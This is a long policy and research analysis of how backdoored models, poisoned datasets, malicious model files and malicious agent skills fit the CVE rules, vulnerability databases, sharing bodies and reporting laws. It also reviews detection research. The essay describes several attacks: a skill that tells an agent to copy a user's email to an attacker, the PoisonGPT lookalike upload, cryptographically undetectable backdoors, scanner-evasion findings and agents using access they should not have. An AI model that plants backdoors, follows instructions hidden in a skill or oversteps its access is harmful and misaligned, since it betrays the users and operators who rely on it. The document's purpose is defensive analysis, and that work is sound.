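Whether a model performs its intended function depends on whose intention counts. If a publisher builds a backdoor into its own model, the model works as the publisher intended and fails only from the user's point of view. NVIDIA presumably takes the user's point of view, because its exception for deliberate poisoning would make little sense from the publisher's.

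NVIDIA's preference for checking origins is sensible when an attacker has swapped one file for another, since a digital signature can reveal the swap. A signature helps much less if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues would have produced a backdoored model that a developer could sign in good faith. If the developer is the attacker, the signature only confirms who made the model. NVIDIA's argument is therefore strongest against IDs for jailbreaks and data extraction, neither of which needs a harmful artifact, and weakest against IDs for backdoored weights, an idea NVIDIA partly accepts.

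### Proposals to widen the category

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) recommends the opposite. The company says that CVE has focused exclusively on vulnerabilities, which leaves out malicious components such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. It wants new AI standards to become part of programs such as CVE, because security teams already use these programs and will adopt standards built on them sooner than separate ones.

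Palo Alto Networks overstates how closed the rules are, since a CNA may assign an ID to a product that someone has made malicious. The gap exists mainly because CVE was built to track mistakes. The company instead stresses that AI systems behave probabilistically while traditional security tools expect fixed rules. That explanation is doubtful because the ban on general-purpose malicious code applies to all software, and separate databases already track malicious packages of ordinary code. The company also groups poisoning with attacks that extract training data by querying a model. NVIDIA has the better answer on extraction attacks, because a model can leak its training data even if nobody has tampered with it.

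Palo Alto Networks has, however, found a real difficulty with poisoned datasets. If an attacker alters a public dataset and ten companies train models on it, a CNA could perhaps treat the altered dataset as a product that has become malicious. But the harmful behaviour appears only in the models, and the rules for counting flaws do not fit this case well. Under these rules, products that do not share the vulnerable code should have separate IDs. The ten models share neither code nor weights, so a CNA would have grounds to issue ten IDs for one act of poisoning. Fine-tuned copies of a single backdoored model could share an ID if the CNA treated weights as a kind of code.

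In 2021, before chatbots were common, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues at the CERT Coordination Center ran a thought experiment about what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* follows the consequences through the usual stages of handling a flaw, from discovery and the receipt of reports to disclosure and response. It covers algorithms, the methods by which models learn, separately from model objects, the particular models that result.

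This distinction resolves much of the disagreement between NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Slightly altered images that fool one classifier usually reflect how classifiers learn, so NVIDIA's worry about repeating the same warning for every model applies. A planted backdoor, however, is specific to one model and anything made from it. Spring and colleagues thought CVE IDs might help even with flaws in algorithms. Academics who studied these flaws had no clear way to reach the people running the affected systems, and the IDs might give both groups a common reference. A thought experiment can't show that this would happen, but it does show that somebody would have to do several other jobs besides assigning an ID.

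In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a process for reporting "flaws" instead of "vulnerabilities". Flaws are a wider category that includes problems with no obvious connection to security. Developers would publish extended model cards, which are documents explaining what a model is for and how it should behave, and an independent panel would settle disputes. This process avoids long arguments over whether a learned behaviour is a "weakness".

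The proposal is too broad for handling harmful artifacts because it includes models that are merely inaccurate or biased. It also relies on developers to describe their models honestly, and an attacker would leave a backdoor out of the model card. An independent panel could reject the attacker's account, but it would need evidence from another source.

### Six cases under the current rules

CVE-2025-32434 is the easiest case. It concerns torch.load, the function that reads saved models in PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running them. Its weights_only option is supposed to prevent a model file from running commands. According to the CVE Record, a file could still run commands in version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed this. PyTorch offered a protection that failed, so this is clearly a vulnerability. As with the transformers flaw, the ID covers only the library,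 so an administrator can't use it to find out whether a model downloaded last year tried to exploit the flaw.

A genuine model that a third party has altered may receive an ID under the rule on modified products. The strongest case would be an attacker taking over a developer's account and replacing the weights. As with xz, people would have downloaded the harmful version under its usual name and would need to know which copies were clean. The case is weaker if the attacker publishes the altered model from a new account, because the developer's own model is unaffected and the copy is arguably a separate product that was malicious from its first release. A CNA could still treat the copy as a modified product, since the rule does not require the modified version to appear in any particular place. The rule fits the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter even less well, because the harm came from a setup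 script that downloaded ordinary malware.

A model file that an attacker builds to carry malicious code should not get a CVE ID. The CVE Program doesn't define "general purpose", but the phrase most naturally covers a payload that would do the same thing in any file, such as opening a connection to the attacker's server. Oddly, if two files on the same hub carried the same payload, only the one based on a well-known model could get a CVE ID.

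The hardest case is a publisher that backdoors its own weights, because neither rule on malice fits. The weights are not general-purpose malicious code, since they do useful work and the backdoor is specific to one model. If the backdoor was there at release, nobody has modified the product either. Only the basic definition remains, and a CNA that accepts harmful behaviour as enough to meet it could assign an ID. The instruction to assign IDs in unclear cases supports doing so. On balance, a CNA may assign an ID, but it could also defend a refusal.

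The procedure for getting that ID is also poorly suited to this situation. If the publisher is a CNA for its own products, it decides first whether its backdoor is a vulnerability. If the publisher isn't a CNA, the finder can apply to the CNA of last resort run by MITRE. MITRE prefers requests from the supplier, but accepts one from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or unreachable. It leaves the finder to coordinate with the supplier, who in this case is the attacker. MITRE also won't publish a record until the essential details are public, and it gives priority to vulnerabilities it can identify with reasonable effort. A suspected backdoor with an unknown trigger would probably be hard to confirm.

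CNAs can disagree about whether even an ordinary flaw is a vulnerability. In January 2026 the CVE Program's Board discussed a dispute in which one CNA did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability, and another eventually published the CVE record. Board members noted that existing guidance does not always cover this situation clearly. A claim that a publisher sabotaged its own model would probably be more contentious, because it is also an accusation.

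A skill that openly documents unwanted behaviour should not get an ID. If a skill's public page states that it sends every document the agent opens to the skill's maker, a user who reads this and installs the skill has accepted it, so it is hard to name a security policy that the skill violates. The rules on default settings support this reasoning: a CNA may decide that a well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability, but should treat surprising or poorly documented defaults as vulnerabilities. The skill may still act against its users' interests, so it can be a harmful artifact without being a vulnerability.

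The word "openly" matters in that example because the user looks at a skill's page, while the agent reads its instruction file. In the email skill that Liu and colleagues examined, the instruction to copy messages to an attacker was addressed to the agent. If the page omits what the instruction file contains, the user has not agreed to it. A CNA could then reasonably find that the skill violates an implicit policy, although it would still have to decide whether the skill was simply malicious code in another form.

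A jailbreak that works on many models should not get an ID for each model. Under rule 4.1.6, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or a particular implementation has a specific flaw. Safety training is arguably an inherently imperfect technique, although the program did not write the rule specifically with jailbreaks in mind. A jailbreak that only produces text the developer did not want may have no security impact. But if a prompt makes an agent run code on someone's computer, as it could with Amazon's tools, the application can have its own ID.

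### What the CVE Program has decided

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 11 December list "CVE Guardrails for AI Assignment" as an agenda item. The following month, an AI Working Group was drafting a document to clarify the program's position on IDs for AI-related vulnerabilities. The group asked its members which specific cases they would give an ID to, and the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January. Some of the disagreement may have been about words, because the group was still working out how to distinguish between basic terms such as "model", "system" and "parameters".

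By the end of April, the group had a first draft of an AI playbook and a proposal for adding AI tags to CVE Records, both due for review on 12 May, according to the CVE Program (2025). The draft playbook it presented to the CVE Program's Board on 1 October focused on bugs in how software loads model files and on prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications, not models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The minutes mention no guidance on backdoored weights or poisoned datasets. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and it is unclear whether the program has since published it.

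A related effort has met a similar problem. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE maintains, is a list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. A CVE Record should normally use it to state what type of flaw the record describes. In April 2026 MITRE added a category, CWE-1446, for weaknesses specific to AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists its four members:

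- failing to detect or handle inputs altered to fool a recognition system
- failing to check what a generative model produces
- failing to neutralise outside text that goes into a prompt
- running a model with insecure settings

None of these describes a planted backdoor. A CNA could fall back on CWE-506, an older general entry for embedded malicious code, but someone reading the record would learn little about what was wrong with the model.

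MITRE acknowledges that researchers still have difficulty separating common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. "Data poisoning", for example, describes what the attacker does. The weakness might be that the developer failed to check the training data, or that the training method learns too readily from a few examples. If the publisher itself planted a backdoor, there may be no such weakness to name.

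MITRE also observes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software, which supports NVIDIA's view. But it describes most weaknesses in terms of insecure behaviour, whether from design, code, configuration or data. On that approach, behaviour learned from data could in principle count as a weakness.

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examines vulnerabilities disclosed in the CVE list from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri built a system of AI agents that can criticize one another's answers, and used it to sort entries into "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" and "Adversarial AI". Because the study starts from the CVE list, it can show how the program has handled AI issues that received IDs, but not how many harmful models, datasets and skills never received one. Even a large supply chain category would not show that the list covers harmful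 artifacts, since it could consist mainly of bugs in libraries such as PyTorch.

The CVE Program could have addressed malicious models when it revised its rules in August 2026. It changed the rules on default settings, imperfect defences and duplicate requests, but kept the 2024 wording on malice. If people come to agree about an issue that resembles a vulnerability without clearly being one, the rules require the program to consider whether and how to update its guidance.

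## What existing databases and sharing bodies cover

People can report a dangerous model to places other than the CVE Program. Public databases collect failures of AI systems, CERT/CC has a team for AI security, and some of the largest AI companies have agreed to warn one another in private. The claim that AI artifacts have no database, CERT or ISAC is therefore too strong. How close it is to the truth depends on what these bodies accept. A good test for most of them is whether they would accept a report of a backdoored model found on a public hub before it has harmed anyone.

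### Databases

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) looks most like an AI version of CVE. A US non-profit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, runs it and accepts outside submissions. AVID's *Database* has two kinds of record: reports, which describe one occurrence with evidence, and vulnerabilities, which describe recurring failures. Entries can cover accidents as well as attacks, and are meant to include enough detail about a particular model or dataset for others to reproduce the problem.

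AVID was small for years. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports. A rebuild in early 2026 added 277 reports, according to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*. The database now focuses on general-purpose AI, including open-weight models, chatbots, agents and the tools for building them. It has also paused new vulnerability records because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, the same disagreement that slowed the CVE Program's working group.

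A backdoored language model would fit AVID's categories, which include "model compromise" and "data poisoning", but most of the reports AVID has imported cover other problems. Of the first 175 reports numbered for 2026, 58 repeat software flaws that already have CVE IDs, 66 describe jailbreaks or prompt injections, and 51 are results from running an automatic scanner on a single model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Judging by their titles, none of the 175 concerns a model, dataset or skill that someone made to harm its users. Four concern ways to fool or crash picklescan, a tool that checks pickle files for malicious code. A reader could learn from these entries how a malicious model might get past a scanner, but not which models have done so.

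The AI Incident Database records events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. It is larger and more active than AVID. As of March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports, according to a count that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. A backdoored model that has harmed nobody does not count as an incident, but the database has a separate category, "issues", for anticipated harm.

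An entry there would do little to help someone who had downloaded the model and needed to check what was on their servers. The standard fields give the name of the system, the organisation that deployed it and the people harmed, but no file hash or version number. Contributors can add more detailed classifications, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries lack them. The database is more useful for studying how AI goes wrong.

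MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, illustrated with a few dozen case studies. One covers an altered model called PoisonGPT. In a 2023 demonstration, the French company Mithril Security edited an open language model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it under a name one letter away from the real developer's. ATLAS helps defenders understand and plan for such attacks. However, MITRE picks case studies because they are instructive, so the catalogue is not a complete list of what to avoid.

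In October 2024 MITRE added a way to share AI incidents in confidence. An organisation sends a description, MITRE removes the identifying details, and a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised version. A company that had deployed a backdoored model could report it this way. Because the submissions are private, outsiders can't tell how many MITRE has received or whether any involved a backdoor.

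The closest thing to a working public list of harmful artifacts is a collection of malicious packages that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, has kept since 2023. It covers ordinary code from registries such as npm and PyPI, where programmers download JavaScript and Python packages. Each malicious package gets an identifier that begins with "MAL", and the records follow the OSV format, a standard layout that lets scanning tools compare package names and versions with what an organisation has installed.

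OpenSSF's collection started with about 15,000 records. In late 2025 Amazon reported more than 150,000 npm packages from a single scheme to collect cryptocurrency rewards, so the total number of records is a poor measure of the number of attackers. But the collection accepts packages that were malicious from their first release, which the CVE rules exclude. OpenSSF could warn people about these packages without first deciding whether they were vulnerabilities.

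A malicious tool server distributed through PyPI would fit this collection. A backdoored model on Hugging Face probably would not, because the collection is organised around package registries and the scanners that use it look for packages, not weights. Extending the collection to model files that contain malicious code looks fairly easy, since Hugging Face keeps a version history for each repository and a record could point to the bad versions. Learned backdoors would be harder to add because reviewers can't confirm them by reading code.

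No public database seems to gather indicators for malicious models in one place. To show what one might contain, Krawczyk and colleagues copied four file hashes and an internet address from an investigation by ReversingLabs. They added a table from another security company, NSFOCUS, which had examined nine malicious models from one Hugging Face user. They concluded that such sources are reliable for some cases but cover very few. A defender who wants a fuller list has to assemble it the same way, from companies' blog posts.

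### Coordinators and hubs

CERT/CC is the obvious coordinator for a backdoored model. Its parent organisation, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023, and finders can report AI problems through VINCE like any other flaw. CERT/CC handles a fairly broad range of problems. In April 2024 it published a note warning that models saved in an older format of Keras, a library for building neural networks, could carry code that runs when someone loads them. In 2025 it published a note about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. A jailbreak, like a backdoor, is not a mistake in a particular line of code, so CERT/CC has little reason to turn away reports of backdoors.

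A backdoored model would still be an awkward case for CERT/CC to coordinate. Keras has known maintainers, and the chatbots belonged to a handful of well-known companies, so CERT/CC knew whom to invite. If the model's publisher is the attacker, an invitation would only alert them. The people who most need to know have downloaded the model or built derivatives from it, and CERT/CC may have no way to find them.

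Hubs have handled most of the practical response to harmful artifacts so far, and no outside coordinator can stop downloads as quickly. Hugging Face disabled the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, and the skill registries took down the skills Liu and colleagues reported.

However, a hub can't delete copies from other sites or people's computers, and taking down a page does not by itself warn earlier visitors. The hub also decides how much to explain. If it removes a model without explanation, a security team that later finds the model on a company server may see only a missing page, just as it would if the publisher had deleted an old experiment.

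### Groups that share in confidence

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about flaws in frontier models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that worry their developers. The agreement would probably cover a member's discovery that someone had poisoned a public dataset that other members also train on. The exchanges are confidential, so it is hard to judge how much the members use the agreement. Most users who download models from hubs, such as hospitals, universities and small software companies, are not members and would hear nothing unless a member chose to tell them.

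In January 2025, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and foreign agencies, published an AI playbook after two exercises with about 150 specialists. The playbook explains what a company should send CISA after an AI security incident or the discovery of a flaw, and what CISA would do with the information. Reporting is voluntary, and the playbook does not include a database of reports. A company could follow it to report a backdoored model, but it is unclear how well the procedure works now because, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration has since cut CISA's staff and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators.

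More than 120 technology organisations in the NVIDIA-led Open Secure AI Alliance announced the newest proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August 2026. Under the draft described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would promptly notify anyone affected. Reviewers would examine the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, its tools, the people running it and its suppliers. Where appropriate, SAFE would publish the lessons as tests, detection rules or recommended settings that other organisations could reuse. No single vendor would control SAFE's governance.

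SAFE's supporters argue that ordinary disclosure does not suit AI agents. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that when a model finds and uses access it should not have, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely makes the news. His argument concerns agents that misbehave when no one has tampered with them. It only partly applies to a planted backdoor, because a backdoored file can have an identifier and people can delete it.

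SAFE could still take such a case, because its reviews would include suppliers and so cover an incident that began with a backdoored model. A model that a researcher found on a hub before anyone deployed it fits less naturally in a system built around operational failures. This is hypothetical for now, because in August SAFE was still a set of draft principles with an open request for proposals.

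Existing ISACs can also help with part of the problem by circulating a malicious model file's hash or the address of the server it contacts. In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages this sharing by protecting companies from some liability when they exchange such information. The Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. In *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* (Riley), 35 trade associations urge Congress to renew it for ten years as part of an unfinished defence bill.

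### The planned AI-ISAC

The US government has been planning an ISAC for AI since 23 July 2025, when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan asked the Department of Homeland Security to establish an AI-ISAC with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, soon responded with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which favours using the centres already in place.

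Six months later the government was still deciding what the centre should be. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was circulating in the government, and that he knew of no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he wanted to balance government and industry leadership and avoid duplicating what companies already had. He also hoped to get the design right so that the industry would not feel a need to set up a parallel group later.

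No one seems to have announced since then that the centre has opened. In July CISA did create ANCHOR-CI. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as a set of councils through which government and infrastructure operators share information and advise the department. These councils could discuss AI, but they are advisory bodies and no substitute for an ISAC. A month later the industry proposed SAFE, which looks rather like the parallel group Andersen had hoped to make unnecessary.

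An organisation called AI-ISAC already exists, separate from the centre in the government's plan. It introduced itself in a public webinar in October 2025. According to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), it monitors physical, geographical and cyber threats as well as those involving AI.

Even if the government's AI-ISAC opens, it may not spend much time on harmful artifacts. Cybersecurity Dive expected members to exchange warnings about sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. Phishing and malware are attacks that criminals carry out with AI, and warnings about them could easily fill the centre's bulletins. Backdoored models would count as vulnerabilities unless the centre defined the term as narrowly as some CNAs do.

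### Programs for bugs that AI finds

Two efforts that began in 2026, a US government clearinghouse called Gold Eagle and a CVE pilot for frontier AI companies, deal with bugs in ordinary software that AI systems help to find. They are easy to mistake for a channel for harmful artifacts because their descriptions mention AI, but only as the tool that finds the bugs.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, with CISA and the Department of War as partners, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A senior official told reporters that the goal was to keep people from wasting effort scanning for or fixing the same flaws, according to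 Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. There is a lot of this work to coordinate, as tests with one Anthropic model, Mythos, reportedly found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in a month, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*.

CISA released the software behind Gold Eagle in August. It takes in reports that people have produced with AI, checks them and looks for duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE. Mondaq says that people with a traditional vulnerability report should keep using VINCE directly, and that companies under attack should use existing incident channels.

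A backdoored model does not fit this design, because the executive order is about validating software vulnerabilities and distributing patches, and nobody can send out a patch for the model's weights. The agencies could accept reports of backdoored models anyway, but they have not said that they will.

Security experts doubt that Gold Eagle will do even its intended job well. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the program can prevent duplicate scans only among its participants, and that other researchers will keep scanning what they like. She also said that CERT/CC lacks the analysts for a program of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Moussouris and others worry that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a tempting target for spies and criminals. She questioned putting the Treasury in charge, since researchers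 and software makers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA, not the Treasury.

Others question whether the clearinghouse is needed. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor, thinks the private sector is already doing the work and that the government should restaff CISA instead. Luta Security lists three private projects that overlap with Gold Eagle and started within about a month of it: Akrites from the Linux Foundation, Athena from Chainguard, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat.

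Some of these critics have a commercial interest in private coordination, but not all of them are hostile. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, said that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is an important role for government. Moussouris thought a clearinghouse that removed duplicates and got fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if the government ran it well. They disagree about whether false reports are still a serious problem. Lorenc called that concern "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become better at using the new models, while Joshua Copeland of the software company Crescendo told TechTarget that Gold Eagle needs minimum standards of evidence and independent technical checks. The program's design supports Copeland, since it includes software for validating reports, which would be an odd choice if few reports needed validation.

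At the launch, the government had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle's daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Of the open questions, staffing matters most for harmful artifacts, because a report about a backdoored model would go to the same CERT/CC analysts who handle the cases Gold Eagle sends on. Gold Eagle's screening could leave them more time for unusual reports, but if it sends them thousands of well-documented bugs, a hard case that won't end in a patch could easily wait.

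The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's temporary CNA status, which runs for an initial six months before a formal review. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have a human check each finding, and suggest a fix where feasible. They may not assign an ID if the product's supplier is a CNA. They must tell any other supplier that it can choose a different CNA, and they may publish after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

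These rules assume an honest supplier who would welcome a proposed fix. The pilot does not prevent a participant from reporting a backdoored model, because the normal CVE rules still apply. But it does not change how those rules treat malice, so the participant would face the same uncertainty as any other CNA. The two companies may be unusually well placed to examine suspicious weights, but the pilot gives them no particular reason to do so.

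### Reports that the law requires

Three recent laws require companies to report serious incidents to a public authority. They cover some of the harm a malicious artifact could cause, but they don't create a channel for disclosing the artifacts themselves.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happen. Lawmakers are still phasing in these rules. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A backdoored model that has caused none of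 these results does not meet the definition, even if it is dangerous.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices on the EU market have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents affecting their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, which neither the AI Act's incident rules nor the Californian law requires.

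How far this duty applies to models is debatable. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software in terms of computer code, which may not include weights distributed without accompanying code. The Act also largely excludes free models that nobody supplies commercially. A company that builds a backdoored model into a commercial product would have a stronger duty to report, but only once attackers were using the backdoor or had caused a severe incident.

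California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, although the Office is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. A hospital that had downloaded an altered copy of a frontier developer's open model would therefore learn little from the report itself.

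All three laws put the duty to report on a company that makes or supplies an AI system or product. Someone who uploads a poisoned model under a false name will not report it, and an independent researcher who finds it does not have to.

### Where the gaps are

The table below shows the existing coverage of four kinds of harmful artifact, with an ordinary bug in AI software for comparison. Malicious code in a model file is the easiest of the four to cover because security teams already know how to recognise it and describe it to one another. Some bodies would accept a report of a learned backdoor or poisoned dataset, but nobody is responsible for tracing models derived from the affected model or dataset and warning their users.

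| Function | Malicious code in a model file | Learned backdoor | Poisoned dataset | Malicious skill or tool | Ordinary bug in AI software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public identifier | Usually none | CVE ID possible, at a CNA's discretion | Unclear | "MAL" identifier if it comes as a software package; otherwise usually none | CVE ID |
| Public record | Security companies' blog posts; a few ATLAS case studies | Fits AVID's categories, but little sign of use | Fits AVID's categories, but little sign of use | OpenSSF for packages; researchers' own lists for the rest | CVE list and NVD |
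| Coordinator | The hub, for copies on its own site | CERT/CC could take the case; nobody traces derivatives | CERT/CC could take the case; nobody traces models trained on the data | The registry, for copies on its own site | Supplier, CERT/CC and, if AI helped find it, Gold Eagle |
| Confidential sharing | Existing ISACs, for hashes and addresses | Frontier Model Forum members; MITRE's service after an incident | Frontier Model Forum members; MITRE's service after an incident | Existing ISACs, for hashes and addresses; SAFE, if it opens | Existing ISACs |
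| Legal duty to report | Only for certain companies, after serious harm or active exploitation | Only for certain companies, usually after serious harm | Only for certain companies, after a resulting model causes serious harm | Only for certain companies, after serious harm or active exploitation | EU manufacturers, once attackers exploit it |

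## How a claim that an artifact is harmful can be checked

Someone who reports a flaw in OpenSSH can usually show the maintainers how to reproduce it, but a person reporting a backdoored model may have only a suspicion, and the publisher may deny it. How well anyone else can test the claim depends on whether the harm comes from code, a substituted file or what the model has learned.

### Code, copies and skills

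A reviewer can read the code in a model file without running it, or run it on an isolated computer and watch what happens. Scanners that only read files tend to flag harmless ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, compares the functions that a pickle file calls with lists of safe and dangerous ones. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). Legitimate models often call the same functions as malicious ones.

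DITTO, the team's scanner, works through a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then judges each suspicious function by how the file uses it. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones over three runs. The team assembled the test set itself and included attacks it had discovered, so DITTO may do worse on attacks that other people devise.

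Running the file produces fewer false alarms but can miss more malicious files. *ModelShield*, the tool in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), runs model files in isolation. It flagged none of 252 harmless files but caught only 47 of 84 malicious ones. Some of the files it missed did nothing malicious while it was monitoring them.

A reviewer can check a claim that someone has swapped or altered a file by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes it. If the developer has published the original's hash, anyone can confirm within minutes that a copy is different. A different hash doesn't prove the copy is harmful, because compressing a model or converting it to another format also changes the hash, so the reviewer still has to find out what the change does. This was easy for the copied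 presentation skill, which had three extra lines, but it is harder for a fine-tuned model because fine-tuning can change billions of numbers.

A person can read a skill, but automated tools are unreliable at distinguishing harmful instructions from legitimate ones. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) tested scanners on malicious and harmless versions of the same skills. Cisco's scanner let through none of the skills that stole data but half of those that made destructive changes. SkillSpector blocked between 47.2% and 87.5% of the harmless versions, depending on the type of harm in the malicious counterpart.

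### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

A learned backdoor has no code to read, and in some cases even a full set of weights may not reveal it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model works well, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from one the company trained honestly.

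Goldwasser and colleagues first consider a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions. The company can take any classifier and add a component that determines the decision whenever one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so the bank will never find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. Someone who examines the network could find the extra component but could not produce an input that activates it.

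They then consider a bank that has all the weights and the training data. Their proof for this case covers a much narrower class of models, which have a single hidden layer of random weights that nobody trains further. The company follows the agreed training procedure but draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. In one version, detecting the pattern would mean solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Another relies on the difficulty of finding a faint signal in noisy data.

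The proof for a bank with full access does not cover today's language models, which have many layers that developers train together. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether the hidden pattern would survive further training. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out a weakness in the lattice version, where someone without the key can find changes to the input that work even better than the company's.

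Bogdanov and colleagues construct their own backdoor for deep networks, which even a detector with unlimited computing power would miss. It still needs a random, untrained first layer and strict limits on the later layers. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is not the attack most people worry about in a chatbot. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 approach to modern networks, but the original proofs no longer apply, so its claim that detection is impractical in those networks is a conjecture.

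The outlook for defenders is better when attackers can only poison training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a model learns entirely from the labels on poisoned examples. If training can teach the model a rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn that rule by running the same training. A rule too hard to learn from examples could not have entered the model this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this.

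To use Kaneko's result, a defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, so it is more useful to someone investigating an attack than to someone with only a suspicion. It also doesn't apply to a publisher who writes the backdoor directly into the weights, so a dishonest publisher has more ways to hide one than an outsider who poisons web pages. In either case, a test that finds nothing does not show that a model has no backdoor.

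### How detectors look for backdoors

Most backdoors that researchers have tested are much cruder than these mathematical constructions. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded several years of research on detecting backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and when clean models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing, but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the report treats detection in large language models as an unsolved problem.

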